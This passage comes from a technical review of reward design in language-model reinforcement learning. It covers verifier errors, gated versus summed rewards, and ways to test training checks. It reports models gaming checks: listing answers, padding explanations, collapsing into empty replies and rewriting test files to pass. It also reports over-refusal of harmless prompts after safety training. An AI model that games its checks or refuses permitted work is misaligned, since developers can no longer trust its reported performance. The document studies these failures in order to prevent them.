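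The weak judge made two to four times as many false accepts as the strong one before training, and about seven times as many wrong credits during training. False accepts and wrong credits are slightly different measures, but the comparison suggests that an audit on the starting model's responses understates the gap between a weak judge and a strong one.

Both judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions. They credited a two-part criterion when the response covered only one part, inferred a claim the response never made, or accepted content that was merely on the right topic. A developer can reduce the first kind of error by splitting compound criteria, but each extra check that a response must pass adds false rejects.

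### Meeting the letter of a check

A check can work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and asked for a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier tested only whether the submitted rule gave every train the right label. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed the check.

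Helff and colleagues exposed gaming in a logic puzzle about trains by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again. A real rule still passes after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained on verifiable rewards, produced such lists, while the models without that training produced none. Of the 498 lists, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. The models differ in many other ways, so two training runs that differed only in the verifier give better evidence. The gap between the pass rates on the original and renamed checks grew from the middle of training when the original check was the reward, and stayed near zero when the renamed check was. The experiment covers one kind of logic puzzle, and most tasks have no equally neat second check.

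Padding is a more familiar form of the same problem. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program is small enough that they could work out exactly which of ten features caused each decision and calculate the true quality of every explanation. One imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. The policy learned to cite seven or eight features when about three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact measure instead raised true quality to 0.87.

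Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and software. The damage appeared in all ten repeat runs and was clearly larger than chance in seven, but its size varied and they couldn't explain the variation. One imperfect verifier, which used a language model to read the explanations, did about as well as the exact measure because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

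### Decline in what no check covers

Better judges don't help with qualities that the checks leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the strong judge, then had frontier models compare its answers with the starting model's. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded against the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

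On a 7-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers were 2.8 times as long as before. The rubrics probably caused this, because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and about 9% was on correctness or things to avoid. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 52% to 50%.

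The strong judge still helped. With the weak judge, overall quality dropped roughly twice as much on medical questions and about five times as much on science. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once, and they present the link between the rubric's contents and the decline as a correlation. The language models that judged overall quality may also be biased, although answers that tripled in length and made more false claims would bother most human readers too.

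A gate built from the same criteria would probably have this problem too, since it also would not check anything the criteria leave out.

### Refusing or saying little

A reward based only on safety, like the one Llama 2 uses on tagged prompts, favours refusals. Adding a quality score inside the gate only partly fixes this. Suppose a refusal has a quality of 0.2 and a full answer 0.8. The refusal earns more on average whenever the safety judge accepts fewer than a quarter of the full answers, which can happen on sensitive but legitimate topics. In that case, the judge's false rejects cause the gaming.

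In the clearest measured case, Chen and colleagues found that one of their models refused harmless prompts much more often after ordinary safety training.

Empty answers can also earn reward in tasks unrelated to safety. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a pass-or-fail judge in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The habit was established within about 170 steps. A minimum-content check would have blocked these answers, but developers who add one should expect the policy to find the shortest text that passes.

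### A procedure for testing the gate

#### Attack each check alone

Before training, the developer should try to fool each check separately. Testing only the whole gate can miss a weak judge, because a format check may happen to reject the same bad responses. The policy can later learn to put those responses in the right format, and the weak judge may then let them through.

The test set should include empty, truncated, padded and off-topic responses, along with responses that assert their own correctness. It also helps to include pairs of responses that differ only in the property the check is meant to measure, so that one should pass and the other should fail. Arunkumar and colleagues used pairs of known quality to calculate how often each verifier scored the worse response higher, counting a tie as half an error. The error rate was 21% for the verifier that the policy later fooled by padding,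 and 50% for a verifier that checked only the final decision. The second verifier gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps because every response passed.

Lyu and colleagues also measure the policy. They define a pattern's exposure as how often the starting policy produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A pattern that appears in 3% of responses and passes 60% of the time would earn about 4.6 rewards per step of 256 responses. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern to take over always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false-accept rate in only six. Accuracy on ordinary answers was misleading. On hard problems, the policy exploited a verifier with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that verifier was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

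The measurement used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run. It covers only the 14 kinds of exploit that Lyu and colleagues already knew about, and it predicts the first takeover but not later ones.

#### Keep one check out of training

The developer needs at least one check that never affects the reward. It should use different evidence from the gate, since judges share blind spots. Options include extra unit tests, a renamed version of the task, a stronger judge on a few hundred prompts, or human reviewers. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators adapt to each other, so training against a monitor can teach a policy to evade it. A check that is added to the reward is therefore no longer held out, and the developer needs a new one.

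A trusted check can still be useful in training even if it is impractical to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated theirs with the faulty verifier. Runs that had levelled off recovered when the trusted check was used once every ten steps, while runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases the policy kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers, so the trusted check limited the damage without removing the exploit.

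#### Read the accepted responses, by difficulty

A random sample of high-reward responses can miss a serious problem on hard prompts. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on 90% of prompts and 0.5% of the time on the rest, and the gate accepts 2% of failed responses. False accepts then make up 80% of accepted responses on the hard prompts but only 0.8% overall. A reader who checks 100 accepted responses at random has a 46% chance of seeing no false accepts, while ten accepted responses from the hard prompts would contain about eight.

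The sample should include a fixed number of accepted responses from each difficulty level, plus extra responses accepted at this checkpoint for prompts that had none accepted at the previous one. If 300 samples from a group contain no exploits, we can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than 1% of that group. With only 30 samples, the upper bound is about 10%.

An agent that searches training samples for exploitation can help detect gaming. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and tests such an agent. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six exploited runs without access to the judge.

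#### Track the qualities that the gate ignores

At each checkpoint, the developer should compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, using a judge that hasn't seen the gate's criteria and doesn't know which model wrote each answer. Length, factual errors, refusals on harmless prompts and scores on unrelated tasks are easy to record. The developer should report each one separately, because an average would have hidden that one quality rose and three fell in Scale's medical run.

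#### Decide in advance when to stop

It's easier to set the stopping rules before anyone has a rising reward curve to defend. These signs justify a halt:

- The training reward rises while the held-out check stalls or falls at two evaluations in a row.
- The share of wrong answers that the gate accepts goes up. Lyu and colleagues used a rise of 5 percentage points, sustained over two evaluations of 200 answers, which is about three times the sampling error at that level.
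- Answers suddenly become much shorter, much longer or nearly identical. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, length dropped as the KL divergence from the starting model surged.
- Almost every response passes although the held-out check shows no matching improvement.

Evaluations have to be frequent, since a check at step 200 would come too late for a policy that settles on empty answers within 170 steps. Lyu et al. evaluated every 10 steps, and Mahmoud et al. every 25.

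Where a strong reference judge costs too much to run that often, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a substitute that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, and it stops shrinking when the learning stops. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the reference models' highest score. The weak judge's reward kept rising until around the last checkpoint, so it gave no signal to stop. The method can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the one it was trained on.

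After a halt, the developer should return to the last checkpoint that the held-out check supports and repair the faulty check. Blocking only the exploit that appeared delays gaming briefly. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the winning pattern and repeated two runs, another pattern became dominant in both, 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Helff and colleagues changed what the check measures by renaming the trains, which removed the incentive to game it in their task. After either kind of repair, the developer should repeat the attacks on each check with samples from the restored policy, which may by then produce some exploits far more often than the starting model did.

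## What direct comparisons of gates and sums show

Most published results compare whole training recipes, so a better score could come from the data, the algorithm or the judges as easily as from the combination rule. A direct comparison changes only the rule. It should also try several weights for the sum, so that the sum isn't judged on a poor choice of weights, and run each version several times to check that differences aren't due to chance. Three sources from 2026 compare the rules directly, but none does all of this.

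### A product against an equal-weight sum

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced VARL, which rewards a response for being correct and for resembling a set of demonstrations. A verifier sets c to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A discriminator estimates the probability D that a response came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. It keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to recognize new patterns that the demonstrations lack. The reward is c·D. For comparison, the researchers replaced this product with the sum c + D and trained on two tasks.

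In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model fixes faulty programs, and the demonstrations are human fixes. The researchers trained on 22,000 examples and tested on 500. When trained with the verifier alone, the model passed the tests by rewriting programs from scratch, against the prompt's instructions. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as verifier-only training, while keeping the model's edits about as small as the human ones.

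In the second task, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns its solution together with the test file, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. The training verifier runs the solution against the returned test file, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and 10% of them contained this hack.

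The two rules performed about equally well on bug fixing, but the product did much better on Countdown-Code. The paper shows both results only as plots and doesn't state how many runs they represent. The number of runs matters for a task like Countdown-Code because hacking tends to either take over a run or hardly appear. In Wong and colleagues' experiments with monitors, screening failed in four of ten runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 60% of the time.

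The paper also reports a hack rate of 1% for VARL, compared with more than 96% for verifier-only training at all three settings of the KL penalty. This is good evidence for adding the second signal, but it doesn't test whether a product works better than a sum.

#### Why the sum rewarded hacking

In this example, the discriminator gives honest responses 0.5, its score when it can't distinguish them from the demonstrations, and gives hacks 0.05. It scores wrong honest answers the same as correct ones. This assumption is plausible because training on the discriminator's score alone did not improve accuracy in bug fixing.

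| Response | c | D | Product, c·D | Sum, c + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hack | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Before training, the model solved about 20% of the problems. At that rate, an honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.7 under the sum and a hack receives 1.05, so the sum favors hacking. Under the product, an honest attempt receives 0.10 and a hack 0.05. These averages are a better guide here than under ordinary GRPO, because Damani and colleagues did not divide by the group's standard deviation.

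The sum gave both signals a weight of 1. In the example, an honest attempt would earn more than a hack if the weight on D were above about 1.8. At a weight of 2, an honest attempt earns 1.2 and a hack 1.1. The paper reports no other weights, so the experiment shows only that an equal-weight sum did badly on this task. A tuned sum might have done better.

The product isn't always safe either. At a 20% success rate, a hack earns more than an honest attempt whenever the discriminator scores the hack above 0.1. In the actual run, hacking increased around step 30 and then fell back to near zero. The researchers suggest that the discriminator learned to recognize hacks once they became common.

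#### Which signal closes the gate

The paper describes the product as a gate that lets the discriminator's score count only in correct responses. On Countdown-Code, hacks get through this gate because they pass the verifier. They lose their advantage because the discriminator can cancel the verifier's reward. With the more usual gated reward c + λ·c·D, a hack would receive at least 1, while an honest attempt would average between 0.2 and 0.3 for any λ up to 1. The result therefore supports letting an independent signal cancel the reward from a verifier that the policy can fool, but it is weak evidence for gating a side signal on correctness.

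The paper explains that in bug fixing the discriminator already favours edits close to the original program, so the sum also leads to small edits. The two signals did not conflict, so there was little for either rule to prevent.

The product needs no weight, which Damani and colleagues count as an advantage, but the policy can still trade one signal for the other. It can halve its pass rate and keep the same reward if the average D of its correct responses doubles. The gated reward c + λ·c·s limits that loss to about 9% of the pass rate at λ = 0.1, but a plain product has no such limit. VARL's accuracy in bug fixing matched that of verifier-only training, so the policy did not make this trade there.

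#### An error in the average reward

The paper gives the average of c·D as the pass rate times the average D over all the policy's responses. The second factor should be the average D over correct responses only, like the m in the earlier formula p·m. The two formulas agree only if correct and wrong responses have the same average D. Suppose half the responses are correct with D = 0.2, and the other half are wrong with D = 0.8. The true average reward is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, but the paper's formula gives 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

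Under the corrected formula, the reward instead pulls correct responses towards the demonstrations and puts no pressure on the form of incorrect ones. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because the training code calculates each response's reward directly and trains the discriminator only on responses that passed the verifier.

### Hard, soft and no gate on 46 proof problems

The three versions of H2R come closest to a direct test of gating on correctness. The model that Tu and colleagues trained with the hard gate solved only two more of the 46 test problems than the soft-gated model, and three more than the ungated one. The small test set and two aspects of the training set-up are reasons to doubt this comparison.

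The first is the group size. Tu and colleagues used GRPO with only two responses per group, so when the two rewards differ, the higher one always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however small the difference. The table shows the advantages for each kind of pair, assuming the two responses have different reasoning grades.

| Pair | Hard gate | Soft gate or no gate |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | +1 for the correct proof, −1 for the wrong one | The same |
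| Both correct | +1 for the better reasoning, −1 for the other | The same |
| Both wrong | 0 for both | +1 for the better reasoning, −1 for the other |

The following calculation assumes that the ungated reward is 0.6 for a correct proof plus up to 0.4 for good reasoning. The judge could give a wrong proof at most 3 out of 5 for reasoning, so the best wrong proof would earn 0.3 and the worst correct one 0.7. If the soft gate only shrinks the reasoning reward of wrong proofs, it produces the same advantages as no gate, and the 2.2-point difference between them would then be due to chance.

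The hard gate differs from the other two only when both proofs are wrong, which at a 30% pass rate is about half of all pairs. In those pairs, the ungated policy learns from the judge's reasoning grades alone. These grades seem to be a poor guide, since 34.2% of wrong proofs in the ungated run received the highest grade a wrong proof could get.

The second reason for doubt is that the hard gate's figure is the best result from nine settings of the reward. They combined three base rewards for a correct proof (0.5, 0.6 or 0.7) with three choices of the reasoning grade that earns the full bonus (3, 4 or 5). Accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 45.7%, a spread almost as wide as the gap between the hard gate and no gate.

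With groups of two, the base reward shouldn't matter, because changing it never changes which of two proofs scores higher. Yet changing only the base reward moved accuracy by up to 3.6 points, which is a useful estimate of the noise that remains after averaging three seeds. The nine hard-gated settings average 42.1%, 0.8 points above the soft gate and 2.9 above no gate.

The hard gate may well be better, as we would expect from the argument about groups of wrong answers. But by the calculation in Verma's book, confirming a 3-point difference would take about 44 runs of each version if separate runs of the same set-up have a standard deviation of 5 points.

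### A search agent with and without its gate

Verma's search agent, whose exact-match accuracy fell by 6.9 points while its training score rose, is the clearest published case of a summed reward going wrong in practice. The reward that replaced the sum was

F1 + F1·σ(F1) · (grounding − cost − redundancy − malformed calls)

where each term in the last bracket has its own weight. The soft gate F1·σ(F1) lets through 73% of the side terms for a perfect answer and none for a completely wrong one.

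Three of the four side terms are penalties, so the gate also keeps them from applying to wrong answers. A completely wrong answer scores 0 whether it follows one search or ten repeated ones. A perfect answer would score below a completely wrong one if its penalties exceeded its grounding reward by more than about 1.37, so the weights have to keep the penalties small.

#### The ablations

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. In the ablation Verma describes, the full agent used the gated reward with Clip-Cov, which keeps the policy exploring by limiting updates to tokens the model is already confident about.

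| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 alone, no side terms | Collapsed and made repeated tool calls, so Verma stopped it at about step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate fixed at a constant | Worst of the four |
| Gated reward without Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy swung up and down |

In the second row, the agent trained on a summed reward did not collapse, which weakens Verma's claim that the first agent collapsed because of the form of its reward. The book concludes that gating improves training but is not necessary for survival. The first agent apparently trained without Clip-Cov, so a loss of exploration may have contributed to its collapse. Run length may also explain the difference. The first agent collapsed at about step 1,300, while the book lists the full version's checkpoints at steps 250, 500 and 750. If the ablations were equally short,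 they would have ended before a similar collapse could happen.

The fixed gate's constant seems, from the description, to multiply the side terms regardless of the answer. If so, the fixed gate is a weighted sum with different weights, and both sums did worse than the gate. This is the closest the book comes to testing more than one weight.

Adding targeted penalties to F1 in an ungated sum helped, since that version kept training after F1 alone had failed. The penalties on cost and repeated searches discouraged needless tool calls. Verma also argues that several signals are unlikely to become uniform within a group at the same time, so the policy can still learn when every answer has the same F1. The same property makes ungated side signals risky, but in this agent the effect seems to have been useful on balance.

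#### How reliable the record is

The ablation chapter describes these outcomes but gives no accuracy scores. The experiments that removed one side term at a time were unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

The evaluations are noisy too. The same version of the agent averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, both with 500 questions per dataset, and the book does not resolve the discrepancy. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in the original collapse. The fall could still be real if both of its figures came from the same evaluation. The gated version also ranked best of its family in both of the 500-question-per-dataset evaluations. But differences this large between evaluations make it unwise to compare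 figures from different chapters.

#### Standardizing each signal separately

Verma also tried standardizing each of the five signals within the group before combining them. The book also calls this method GDPO, but distinguishes it from Liu and colleagues' method. None of its four versions beat the gated reward with Clip-Cov. One failed without a recorded score, one crashed, one ran out of memory at about step 213, and one had learned nothing by about step 250.

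The book offers two explanations. First, searching well tends to improve grounding but also raise cost, so the signals for grounding and cost can pull the policy in opposite directions. Second, when every signal is on the same scale, correctness no longer takes priority. Both explanations are reasonable, but two of the four runs ended for technical reasons. Liu and colleagues got good results on tool calling with only two signals, so the number of signals may matter. These failures don't rule out separate standardization, but they are a reason to test it before relying on it.

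### Comparisons that tried several weights

Only a few comparisons test the ungated sum at more than one weight. Tao and colleagues did, and their method, HERO, which uses the verifier to set reward bands, averaged 3.3 points higher than the best weighted sum of the same two signals.

This is the strongest result against a tuned sum, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. HERO also rescales the reward model's scores within each group, which limits how far an extreme score can move the total. Unlike a hard gate, it still ranks the answers when all of them are wrong. Its advantage may come as much from limiting the reward model's scores as from giving the verifier priority.

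Lee and colleagues also tried three weights for a length term on wrong answers. The table lists their result with the other comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of the rule.

| Task | Rules compared | Result | Seeds and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, Damani and colleagues | Product against sum | About equal | Seeds not stated; sum tested only at equal weights |
| Countdown-Code, Damani and colleagues | Product against sum | Product much better, with far less hacking | Seeds not stated; sum tested only at equal weights |
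| Proof problems, Tu and colleagues | Hard gate, soft gate, no gate | 45.65%, 41.30%, 39.13%, on 46 problems | Three seeds for the hard gate, whose figure is the best of nine settings |
| Search agent, Verma | Smooth gate, plain sum, gate fixed at a constant | Smooth gate best; plain sum survived but did worse; fixed gate worst | Seeds not stated; no systematic search over weights |
| Mathematics, Tao and colleagues | Bands set by the verifier against weighted sums | 62.0% against 55.9–58.7% | Several weights tried for the sum |
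| Brevity in mathematics, Lee and colleagues | Length reward on correct answers only, or on all answers | One of two runs collapsed, against three of three | Two seeds for the first rule; one run at each of three weights for the second |
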